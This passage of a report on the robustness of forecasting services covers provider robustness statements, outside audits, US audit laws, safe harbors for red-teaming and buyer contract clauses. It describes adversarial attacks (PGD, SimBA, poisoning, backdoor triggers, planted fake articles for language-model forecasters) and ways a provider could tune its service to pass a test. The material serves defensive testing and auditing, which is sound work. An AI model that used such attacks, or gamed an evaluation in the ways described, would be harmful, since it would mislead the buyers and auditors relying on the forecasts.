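The retailer's provider could publish a statement like the one below without waiting for any of this. The service and results in the statement are invented.

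| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Model 4.2, with a 336-hour window, a 36-hour horizon and no side information. Tests ran from 5 to 16 October 2026. |
| Threat model | A business with 4% of the retailer's demand lowers its own readings by up to half, in at most 24 hours of the window. It can run a copy of the model. It succeeds if the forecast for 6–7 p.m. tomorrow falls by at least 1 MWh. |
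| Data | 728 noon queries from one retailer, from 2 October 2024 to 29 September 2026. The provider did not train or tune the model on them. |
| Attacks and query budgets | PGD with the model's parameters (300 steps, five random starts) and SimBA (2,000 queries per window). The provider counted the more damaging attack for each day. |
| Controls | The same percentage reductions in 24 random hours. Unaltered queries gave identical forecasts when repeated. |
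| Results, with 95% intervals | The attack succeeded on 18% of days (12–25%) when the business knew every customer's readings, and on 7% (4–11%) when it estimated the others from public grid data. Changes at random hours succeeded on 1% (0–3%). The largest fall was 2.4 MWh. |
| Pass mark, set before the test | Success on at most 10% of days with estimated readings |
| Defences active | The service returns a 14-day average if the model's forecast differs from it by more than 5 MWh. The attacks allowed for this. The rule replaced 11 of the 728 clean forecasts. |
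| Not tested | Several businesses acting together, tampering that continues for weeks, false temperature forecasts, poisoned training data, model extraction and membership inference |
| No longer valid if | The provider changes the model, the window or the defence; the retailer adds side information; any customer exceeds 4% of demand; or a year passes |

The documented version needs to include the settings because they can change without the buyer noticing. A BigQuery customer who doesn't choose a version of TimesFM currently gets 2.5, while 3.0 is available as a preview. If Google Cloud changes the default to 3.0, the same request will go to a different model with a different default window. For the retailer's 336 readings, version 2.5 automatically selects a window of 512 values, whereas version 3.0 defaults to 2,048. The ISO draft also recommends retesting a network that moves to hardware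 with different numerical precision.

The retailer can use the threat model to judge whether the test resembles its own situation. If one customer accounted for 10 per cent of its demand, it would need a different test. It can use the description of the data in the same way, since results from a retailer that mainly supplies homes may not apply to one that mainly supplies factories.

Listing the attacks and their budgets helps a reader tell whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the search was weak, like the 500-query ZOO attack in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The provider in the example uses both PGD and SimBA to guard against gradient masking.

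In the controls, random changes succeeded on only 1 per cent of days, which shows that the attack depends on choosing the hours well. The controls also show that this service has a noise floor of zero.

The 7 per cent result meets the pass mark, but its interval extends to 11 per cent, so the true rate could be too high to pass. The provider resampled four-week blocks to allow for the overlap between windows. Treating the 728 days as independent would have narrowed the interval for the 18 per cent result to about 15 to 21 per cent.

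The entry on defences matters because the results apply only while those defences are running. A customer who hosts the model, as Nixtla allows with a version of TimeGPT, would lose any defences that run only on the provider's servers. The number of clean forecasts that the rule replaced shows how much the defence interferes when there is no attack.

A provider's statement of its test results should list the attacks the provider did not test, because a reader could otherwise easily take the statement as a general assurance of safety. It should also specify when the results stop being valid, so that the provider does not cite an old result after the model or the customers have changed.

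When providers document the version of a language-model forecaster, they must include the underlying language model, the search engine and any list of allowed sources. They should report the exposure, the reversal rate after reading and the noise floor separately, so readers can see whether the weakness lies in the search or the model.

### What to publish and what to hold back

A provider could object that a statement like this helps attackers. It lists which attacks work and which nobody has tested, and an attacker could compare several providers' statements to find the weakest forecaster. Some details, such as the alarm threshold, would be directly useful. The attack that multiplied every reading by a constant required that threshold but no access to the forecaster.

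The objection is weakest where an attacker can run the same tests on a public model, or practise on a private one through a subscription. The retailer could do the same, but it has less reason to develop attacks and may not employ anyone who knows how. Secrecy therefore tends to keep more information from buyers than from determined attackers. It may still deter less capable attackers, such as a business owner who would never run PGD but could follow a list of the best hours to switch off a freezer.

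A provider can publish how often an attack works without publishing how to carry it out:

| Reader | What the provider shares |
|---|---|
| Public | The one-page statement, without the exact settings of the defences |
| Buyer | Results on the buyer's own data, the hours most at risk and the settings that affect its forecasts |
| Auditor | The altered inputs, the attack code, the alarm thresholds and the full test records |

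If anyone with a credit card can become a buyer, the second level is hardly more private than the first. The provider should then share the more sensitive details only with identified customers who have agreed to keep them confidential. The contract determines what a buyer can insist on receiving.

Testing with adaptive attacks also makes disclosure safer. If the 7 per cent figure comes from tests in which the attacker knew about the 5 MWh limit, publishing the limit shouldn't make that attack more successful. If the figure depends on keeping the limit secret, the provider should say so in the statement, since an attacker may be able to find the limit by querying the model.

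Withholding details also lets a provider hide embarrassing results by showing them only to the auditor. To prevent this, the public statement should list every test the provider ran and its success rate, even when the method stays confidential. The auditor can compare that list with the full records. The provider may be justified in briefly delaying publication while it fixes a newly discovered weakness, but it should set a publication date at the start so that a slow repair doesn't keep buyers uninformed indefinitely.

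## What an outside audit can establish

The figures in the invented robustness statement come from the provider's tests of its own service, so the retailer has to take them on trust. An outside auditor can repeat those tests and run new ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as including both, along with access to the company's non-public information. The paper is about developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but much of its advice also suits forecasting services.

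The public documentation of TimeGPT, Chronos-2 and TimesFM mentions no outside audit. The closest equivalent for a commercial forecaster is academic work such as Ma and colleagues' attacks on TimeGPT.

### An audit from start to finish

The auditor and the provider first agree on the scope and the threat model. They can start from the provider's own threat model, but Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the company's. The provider in the example didn't test several businesses acting together, so the auditor should add that attack if the retailer supplies three cold-storage companies with the same owner.

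Once the provider and the auditor have agreed what the auditor may see, the provider freezes the version under test, including the defences and the software around the model. If the service always returns the same forecast for the same input, the auditor can check the freeze by sending the same 20 queries every morning and looking for changes. Some of these queries should come from an ordinary customer account. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that developers who know an auditor's test cases can change the output on those cases without fixing the flaw.

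A language-model forecaster is harder to keep constant because the news changes every day. The auditor can save the articles the system retrieves for each question and reuse them, then repeat part of the test with live search.

The next step is to reproduce the provider's results. With the same code and 728 queries, the auditor should get the same 7 per cent success rate. If not, the provider has made a mistake or left something out of its records. The auditor should then repeat the test on days the provider hadn't seen. In October and November 2026, a 7 per cent rate would mean about four successes in 61 days, so a dozen would suggest that the published figure is too low or that conditions have changed.

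The auditor then designs new attacks that take the defences into account. Casper and colleagues point out that a company's internal test results help an auditor see which further tests would be useful. If the provider has already run PGD and SimBA on single days, the auditor's time is better spent on tampering that continues for weeks.

These attacks should target the whole service as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system by testing one part of it. An auditor who downloaded Chronos-2 and attacked it on a laptop would miss the provider's input checks and its fallback to a 14-day average. Testing only the complete service is also a mistake, because it doesn't show whether the model or the fallback stopped an attack. Running the same attacks with the fallback on and off shows which one did, and how much protection customers lose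 if they host the model themselves.

The audit report should describe the auditor's access and every attack, including those that failed. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions.

After the provider fixes a weakness, the auditor repeats the original attack and tries a version adapted to the fix. Later changes can also make the report out of date, sometimes within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. The 20 daily queries could continue after the audit to detect such changes, and any unexplained change would prompt a retest.

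### What each level of access allows

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. The table applies them to forecasting.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | The service's forecasts for any input | Proof of a weakness, if an attack works | Whether a better attack exists, and which part of the service stopped the ones that failed |
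| Output distributions and logs (grey-box) | Every sampled path, the articles each agent read, and a record of alarms and fallbacks | The separate effects of search, model and defences | Why the model reacts as it does |
| Model parameters (white-box) | Gradients, the model's internal calculations and the ability to retrain a copy | Stronger attacks and, for small models, sometimes a formal proof | Where a weakness came from |
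| Training and process records (outside-the-box) | Training data, source code and internal test reports | Signs of poisoned data, and of tests that the provider didn't publish | How the live service behaves, unless the auditor can also query it |

An auditor who can only query a forecasting service can prove that it has a weakness but can't rule one out. One altered input window that lowers the evening forecast by 2.4 MWh is proof, and anyone with the same access can check it. But 10,000 failed attempts leave almost all possible alterations untried. Casper and colleagues explain that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions.

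The source code can sometimes supply those assumptions. If it shows that the service always applies its fallback rule, the auditor can confirm without any queries that the 11 MWh limit on what the cold-storage company can do holds for every attack. The auditor still has to confirm that the live service runs this code.

Backdoors are especially hard to find with queries. If a trigger consists of four hourly values in each of three series, there are $20^{12}$, or about $4\times10^{15}$, possible triggers even when the auditor rounds every value to one of 20 levels. The auditor is more likely to find a backdoor by searching the training records, which may show that one account uploaded hundreds of series containing the same odd pattern.

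Not everyone agrees that auditors need access to a system's internals. While lobbying on the EU AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues cite this claim and call it unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for queries, which it calls the minimum for an informative audit. Queries show how the actual system behaves and carry less risk than deeper access.

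The forecasting experiments mostly support giving auditors the parameters, since PGD did far more damage to the first TimesFM model than SimBA did. An auditor with the parameters should still run query-based attacks, in case of gradient masking.

#### Keeping the model secret

A provider such as Nixtla may worry that an auditor will leak its private parameters. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the risk. The provider can build an interface that runs the auditor's calculations on the model without releasing the parameters, so a single request could return the whole gradient. The interface needs some limits, because certain combinations of internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters. The provider can also give the auditor a mock model and mock data for developing the tests, then run those tests on the real model and data.

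Auditors can also work on the provider's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites.

Even with deep access, the auditor has to trust the provider to some extent. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now and describe the lowest as the best of current practice. A forecasting auditor can at least check that the provider has handed over the model customers use, by running it on a separate computer and comparing its forecasts with those from a customer account.

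### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the auditor picks 300 cases independently and at random, runs the same attack on each, and never succeeds. If the attack's true success rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be

$$0.99^{300}\approx0.05.$$

The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. More generally, $n$ failures and no successes give an upper limit of

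$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If an auditor tests an attack on 30 randomly chosen cases and it never succeeds, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate on similar cases is no more than about 10 per cent. With no successes in 300 cases, this upper limit falls to 1 per cent, and with none in 3,000 it falls to 0.1 per cent. A single success in 300 cases raises the limit from 1 to 1.6 per cent.

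The calculation depends on the cases being independent, and successive days often aren't. If the attack works only during cold spells, for example, a test run only in mild weather will miss it, however many days it covers. If vulnerable periods last about four weeks, the provider's 728 days contain only about 26 independent cases, and a clean result on all of them would put the limit at 11 per cent instead of 0.4 per cent.

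A low average success rate can also hide a serious weakness. A rate of 1 per cent might mean the attack works every time on three or four days a year. An attacker who could recognise those days in advance, perhaps by running a copy of the model on estimated readings, would wait for them. Auditors should therefore test extra cases on unusual days, such as public holidays, and report them separately.

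If the auditor tries several attacks on each case, the simplest approach is to count a success whenever any of them works. The 1 per cent limit then covers all the attacks together. With ten separate limits, each at 95 per cent confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 40 per cent if the tests were independent, and higher if they weren't.

Tests of language-model forecasters rarely give such a clean result, because of the forecasters' noise floor. Suppose 5 per cent of forecasts reverse in a group of 300 with a planted article, and 5 per cent reverse in a separate group of 300 without one. The difference is zero, but its 95 per cent margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the article could still be reversing a further 3 per cent of forecasts.

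None of these limits applies to a better attack. More FGSM tests on TimesFM 2.0, for example, would never have revealed the additional damage that PGD caused. An auditor can roughly estimate the safety margin by raising the perturbation budget until the attack works. If the cold-storage company would have to hide three times as much consumption as it plausibly could, a somewhat better attack would probably still fail. If 10 per cent more would be enough, a slightly better attack could overturn the clean result. Raising the budget also checks that the attack code works, since broken code would produce 300 failed attacks too.

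### Which companies must have an audit

US audit laws don't cover most forecasting providers. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. California and New York already had safety and reporting laws for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require an annual audit by an independent third party, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

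The audit rule covers "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Numeric forecasters take far less computation to train. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of data, so Chronos-2, with 120 million parameters, would have to process about $10^{17}$ pieces to reach the threshold. A company that builds a forecaster on another developer's language model isn't covered either, unless it also trains a frontier model.

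Google almost certainly qualifies because of its Gemini models, but its audit wouldn't have to cover TimesFM. The auditor checks compliance with the act's rules on catastrophic risk, which don't cover a manipulated demand forecast. The act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight, or a model escaping control.

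Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the act with audit rules in the EU's Digital Services Act and a South Carolina law, but those rules concern online content. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require annual audits of large frontier developers, according to BillTrack50, and would override some state laws. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that House members introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 and that it went to two committees. The bill is also about frontier models, so it would do little for the retailer.

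### Independence, payment and qualifications

A forecasting provider that wants a voluntary audit can still borrow from the Illinois rules. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the job, but the developer can restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on site. The report must describe the method, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

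Under these rules, the developer can still choose and pay its own auditor. An auditor who writes a harsh report can lose the next year's work even if this year's fee is safe. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for research into other ways of paying auditors. A forecasting provider could sign a contract for several years that it can't end because of a bad result, or a group of buyers could share the cost of the audit.

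Finding a qualified auditor may be harder than paying one. The Illinois law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the profession the law describes doesn't exist. A forecasting audit needs a different mix of skills. The auditor has to write adaptive attacks, understand time series, and know enough about buying electricity to tell a costly error from a harmless one.

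ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), covers part of this. It is for organisations that certify AI management systems, meaning the policies and procedures a company uses to manage its AI. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, an existing standard for certifiers. The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), explains that the standard includes specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff because the market is new.

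The certificate concerns a company's management, so a provider could have excellent procedures for handling AI risks and still have a model whose forecasts lose their daily pattern when someone changes a few readings. The retailer should therefore ask what attacks an auditor has run before. It could also give candidate auditors a small forecaster with a known weakness and see which of them find it.

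### Testing without the provider's permission

An auditor hired by the provider has permission to attack the service, but a researcher with an ordinary subscription may not have permission. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review of seven major generative AI developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. Their terms of service often prohibited such testing, and the companies could suspend the accounts of researchers who reported flaws. The review didn't include forecasting companies, so a researcher has to read each provider's terms, which may allow sending altered sales figures but prohibit copying the model through its API.

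*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), the paper behind the Stanford brief, proposes that companies promise not to take legal action against researchers or close their accounts for good-faith research that follows established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. A company alone shouldn't decide what counts as good faith, since it has an interest in the answer.

US law gives security researchers only partial protection. The Justice Department tells prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but under the policy's own terms, nobody can rely on it as a legal right. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 review, lists this among other limits. None of the ten bills it covers, including the Illinois law and three others already enacted, has a safe harbor for such research.

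Copyright law is somewhat clearer. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused to exempt AI research from the ban on bypassing access controls, partly because it concluded that several common methods don't break the ban. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists these methods, which include getting around rate limits and opening a new account after a suspension. Someone testing a forecasting API might do both, and a tester who does could still face a claim under anti-hacking laws or for breach of contract.

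The ban already has an exemption for security research. That exemption looks set to continue until October 2030, since the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) proposes to renew every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices.

A provider can authorise outside testing without waiting for a change in the law. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* offers companies standard wording that authorises good-faith AI research, including tests of robustness. Companies that adopt it can't withdraw the protection retroactively. According to HackerOne, they also promise not to sue researchers, waive some restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim.

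The protection covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. This is enough for a numeric forecaster running on the provider's own servers. But a language-model forecaster may depend on one company's model and another's search engine, and the provider can't authorise attacks on either. The protection also covers only research designed to avoid harming the public, so it wouldn't protect a researcher who published a false story about the reactor to see whether the forecaster found it.

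## What buyers can require by contract

A buyer can get permission to test a service by writing it into the contract. The contract can also require the provider to disclose information that testing cannot reveal.

### What a buyer can't find out by testing

The electricity retailer could send the service thousands of altered windows and still not know what data trained the model, whether outsiders could have added to that data, or whether the provider retrains on customers' uploads. A ban on training with the retailer's own data would protect its confidential information but not its forecasts, because the poisoned series would come from other customers.

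Past incidents are also invisible from outside. If an attacker rehearses on their own account, only the provider's logs will show it.

Testing reveals some other things late or only in part. Sending the same queries every day will reveal a new model, but only after the retailer has bought power based on that model's forecasts. The retailer's tests might show that the service falls back to a simple average but miss a detector that none of them triggered. If the provider rents its model from another company, the retailer may not learn of that company until it withdraws the model.

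### Existing rules and templates

Governments and financial regulators have written terms for buying AI or other software. These terms don't bind the retailer, but it can borrow from them.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which replaced a 2023 version, are a voluntary template for public bodies. Private companies can use them too (Cooley, *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*).

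In the US, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), issued by the White House budget office (OMB) and known as M-25-22, sets out what federal agencies should put in AI contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, has since written its own clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026 after drafts in March and June. Formal rulemaking is still to follow. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause covers only products in which a language model is a material feature. So it would cover a language-model forecaster but not TimeGPT.

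Banks have separate rules. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed their contracts with technology suppliers since January 2025. In the US, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The new guidance excludes generative AI, so it probably covers numeric forecasters but not language-model ones, the reverse of the GSA clause.

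The DORA row includes terms that apply only when the service supports one of the bank's critical or important functions.

| Text | Robustness | Testing by the buyer | Documentation | Model changes | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses | An "appropriate" level, with measures for the buyer to fill in | An audit once a year or after a substantial modification | Signed test reports, training data and outside components | New assessment after a substantial modification, but no advance notice | A reporting procedure, with no deadline for telling the buyer |
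| M-25-22 | No standard | Regular evaluation on data the vendor can't see | The vendor's test procedures | Encourages performance standards and a return to the old version if the new one fails | Nothing |
| GSA clause | Reasonable efforts at accuracy, with no standard for robustness | Automated assessments | Proof of compliance | Notice within seven days if a change makes outputs materially worse | Notice of material violations within 72 hours |
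| DORA | Measurable service targets, none for altered inputs | Audits, inspections and penetration tests | A full description of the service, with data locations and subcontracting terms | Notice of developments that could seriously affect the service | Help from the supplier, free or at a price agreed in advance |
| Federal Reserve guidance | Nothing on attacks | Validation and monitoring by the bank | An understanding of the model's design, data and performance | Nothing on notice | Nothing |

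None of these texts limits how much an altered input may change an output. The EU clauses come closest, since they list adversarial examples and poisoned data among the threats a supplier may need to address. But their annex on robustness has a space only for the measures the supplier must take, whereas the annex on accuracy has one for the levels it must reach. A supplier could install a weak detector and describe the resulting robustness as appropriate, and the buyer would find that hard to dispute.

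That vagueness also weakens the EU clauses' rules on changes. A modification counts as substantial only if it affects compliance with the clauses or alters the system's purpose. If nobody has defined the term, a provider can easily conclude that its new model doesn't affect robustness.

In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells objects that the update barely changed the article on robustness, and that the lighter version, for systems that aren't high-risk, has no default terms on audits or corrective action. The retailer's demand forecast probably isn't high-risk, but the retailer would do better to start from the stricter version.

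DORA gives a bank strong rights against its suppliers, but DORA's purpose is to keep computer systems secure and available. A loan applicant that inflates its sales history doesn't break into any system, so the resulting false forecast may not count as an incident under DORA. The Federal Reserve guidance recommends that banks validate a vendor's model even when the vendor withholds the code. However, the guidance isn't enforceable, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism just for departing from it.

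The GSA drafts are a good source of specific numbers. The March version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), gave agencies 30 days to try a major new model, or 15 days for a minor one, before the contractor withdrew the old model. It also required contractors to report security incidents within 72 hours and keep relevant logs for at least 90 days. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the final clause still combines notice of a change with access to the new model and tests by the buyer. The article recommends the same combination to private companies. Notice would do little for the retailer if it couldn't try the new model during the notice period.

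### Why a promise of robustness is hard to enforce

Suppose the contract states only that the model is robust against adversarial inputs, and the cold-storage company then sends false readings that lower the evening forecast by 1 MWh. To win a claim, the retailer would have to show that a robust model would have done better. But every useful forecasting model responds to its input, and the contract doesn't define how much the forecast can change before the model fails to be robust. The provider could present tests with random noise that the model passed. It could also argue that the forecast would have been wrong anyway, and the retailer couldn't disprove this without the true readings, which the company never sent.

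A test that either side can run avoids most of this argument. The contract might read:

> The retailer chooses 60 days from the past two years. For each day, it may lower up to 24 of the 336 hourly totals by up to 2 per cent. It chooses the changes with SimBA, using at most 2,000 queries and estimated readings for every customer except the cold-storage company. The service passes if the forecast for 6–7 p.m. falls by at least 1 MWh on at most ten of the 60 days.

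If the provider has promised a success rate of at most 10 per cent, a service with a true rate of exactly 10 per cent would exceed a limit of six days in 60 about 39 per cent of the time by chance. It would exceed a limit of ten days about 3 per cent of the time, while a service with a true rate of 20 per cent would do so about two times in three. These figures assume that the days are independent, so the retailer should spread its 60 days across the two years. The test takes about 120,000 queries, which would cost roughly $1,200 at the price Ma and colleagues paid for TimeGPT.

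#### Tuning to the test

A provider can prepare for a precise test. It could train the model against SimBA but leave it vulnerable to other attacks, or protect the forecast for six to seven but neglect the hour after. It could also return the average of the whole window for every hour. The company could barely move that forecast, but the retailer couldn't use it. The contract therefore also needs to set a minimum accuracy on unaltered data, measured on the same days.

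Keeping part of the test secret makes it harder for the vendor to tune its model to the test. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that M-25-22 requires agencies to evaluate systems on data the vendor can't see, and that GSA's June draft didn't require the government to reveal its benchmarks. The retailer could put the perturbation budget and the pass mark in the contract but not tell the vendor which days it will test. To show that it didn't pick the days after seeing the results, it could give a third party a sealed list of them before the test starts.

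A secret attack method is harder for a provider to accept, since it can't know in advance whether its service will pass. The contract can address this by setting different consequences for known and unknown attacks. If the service fails against SimBA, a known attack, the retailer gets the remedies in the contract. If a new attack within the same budget succeeds, the provider only has to investigate, fix the weakness by an agreed date and add the attack to the next year's test.

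### Clauses for the electricity retailer

The numbers in this table are suggestions for the running example. A buyer with larger losses or slower decisions would choose others.

| Demand | Evidence that satisfies it | Threshold | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written disclosures | Signed answers on data sources, retraining on uploads, past incidents, outside models and active defences | Before signing, with corrections within 14 days of any change | Termination and a refund if an answer was knowingly false |
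| Test report | The provider's robustness statement and the dated results behind it | Before signing and after every retest | No fees until the report arrives |
| Permission to attack | Written authorisation and a test account with the same model and defences as the live service | 120,000 queries a year, with at most ten successes in 60 days | 30 days to fix the weakness and a free retest, then termination if it fails again |
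| Version pinning | A version number in every response, checked with 20 fixed queries a day | No change for 12 months, except urgent security fixes | Return to the agreed version within 24 hours |
| Notice and retesting | A description of the change, new test results and access to both versions | 30 days before a new model, 15 before a minor update | The retailer stays on the old version until the new one passes |
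| Logs | The input received, version, defence actions and forecast for any date the retailer picks | Kept for 13 months and delivered within five working days | If a log is missing, the provider has to prove that its service worked as agreed |
| Incident notice | The times, the forecasts affected and the steps taken so far | 24 hours after the provider first suspects tampering | A fee credit for each day's delay, and termination for concealment |
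| Exit | A written transition plan and a certificate of deletion | 60 more days of service at the same price, with deletion 30 days after that | Refund of prepaid fees and continued access until the provider complies |

The retailer buys power every day at noon, so a 72-hour deadline for incident notices could let it make three more purchases on bad forecasts. A 24-hour deadline would limit that to one or two. The contract should define an incident to include evidence that someone altered an input to move a forecast, even if nobody broke into the provider's computers. The definition should also cover attacks rehearsed on other accounts. The provider can warn the retailer, without naming the customer involved, that someone is testing attacks on electricity series.

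With thirteen months of logs, the retailer can compare a suspicious month with the same month a year earlier and may notice that a customer's consumption has dropped for no good reason. The retailer can store its own queries and the forecasts it receives, but it can't record which model version produced a forecast or whether a defence intervened unless the provider includes this in the response.

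Version pinning gives an attacker a year to study the same model, and the retailer misses any improvements. The exception for urgent fixes prevents the worst of these problems, as long as the provider announces the fix within a day and retests afterwards. Without that condition, the provider could describe any update as urgent.

If the provider has fine-tuned a model on the retailer's data, the deletion clause should cover any copy of that model as well as the data. Otherwise the model would still be open to membership inference after the contract ends.

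#### Remedies other than damages

Few providers would agree to pay for the retailer's losses, although that is the most obvious remedy. A 1 MWh shortfall every day would cost the retailer about €44,000 a year, while TimeGPT's $99 plan costs less than $1,200 a year, which is too little for a provider to sensibly insure all its customers' purchases.

Public buyers also accept limits on liability. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA capped a contractor's liability for the cost of shutting down a failed system at 25 per cent of the order. The same percentage of a $1,200 subscription would be $300, too little to deter a supplier. The right to return to an old version, stop paying or leave early is worth more to the retailer, because the retailer can use it before losses build up. The final GSA clause lets the government suspend use of a model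 at any time. For the retailer, suspension is practical only if it has another forecast ready, even a simple one such as the 14-day average.

#### Changes for a language-model forecaster

The clauses need some adjustment for the question about the reactor. The provider can keep the language model, the instructions and any list of allowed sources fixed, but not the news or a third-party search engine. The log should therefore include the articles each agent read and when it retrieved them. The test has to run on a private copy of the service, where the provider inserts fabricated articles. A suitable threshold might be a reversal rate no more than 10 percentage points above the noise floor after an agent reads one such article. Repeat runs and a second set of articles would show whether a pass was due to chance.

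### Providers' objections and possible compromises

Providers may object that these clauses expose trade secrets. Contractors raised this objection to GSA's first draft, and GSA stated in the June version that they didn't have to disclose source code, model parameters or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The retailer needs none of these for its 60-day test, which requires only queries. If it wants a white-box test, an independent auditor can run one and give the retailer the success rates. The training data disclosures can cover the sources and whether outsiders can add to them, without including the data.

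Cost is a stronger objection when a buyer wants interviews, site visits or tests on its own systems. Under the EU clauses, the buyer pays for the auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's time, but the supplier gets no fee if the audit finds that it has broken the agreement. Private contracts could copy this arrangement. For query tests, the provider could include one test a year in the price and charge its normal rate for any others.

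Letting customers attack the service creates a security risk, because a customer could use the permission to prepare a real attack. The cold-storage company, for example, could buy a subscription and use its 120,000 test queries to rehearse one. A provider can limit the permission to customers it has identified and to series they can show a legitimate need to test. It can also require customers to report any successful attack and keep the method confidential until the provider has fixed the weakness.

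Many providers run one model for all their customers, so they can't maintain a separate version for each buyer or let one buyer's test slow the service for everyone else. They could keep the previous version available to everyone for 60 days after an update and schedule large tests for quiet times. The retailer would lose the right to stay on one version for 12 months, but it would still have time to test the new model and switch providers if the model failed.

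Contract terms are harder to apply when the provider gets its model from another company. PSC, a trade association for US government contractors, told GSA that the agency's draft placed unworkable obligations on developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (PSC 2026). A provider that downloads Chronos has no contract requiring Amazon to report incidents or answer questions. But it has a fixed copy of the model, so it can promise to test that copy, record where it came from and announce any replacement. A provider that rents a model through another company's API should pass on change notices within a day of receiving them and disclose the shortest notice it can expect.

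#### Buyers with little bargaining power

A small retailer that accepts a website's standard terms can't negotiate eight clauses. The final GSA clause overrides a contractor's conflicting click-through terms, but a private buyer with a $99 subscription can't require the same of a vendor.

A small retailer can still ask for terms that the provider can easily grant and that would help every customer, such as a version number in each response, 30 days' notice of a new model, and a sentence in the terms of service that permits robustness tests on a customer's own data. Several small retailers could make the request together and share one test, but each would need to check that the test data resembled its own.

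If the provider refuses, a retailer on a monthly subscription can at least leave at little cost. The retailer could also download Chronos or TimesFM and run it on its own computers. It could then keep the same version for as long as it liked, test it without asking the provider, and store complete logs, but it would have to build its own defences and do the testing itself.
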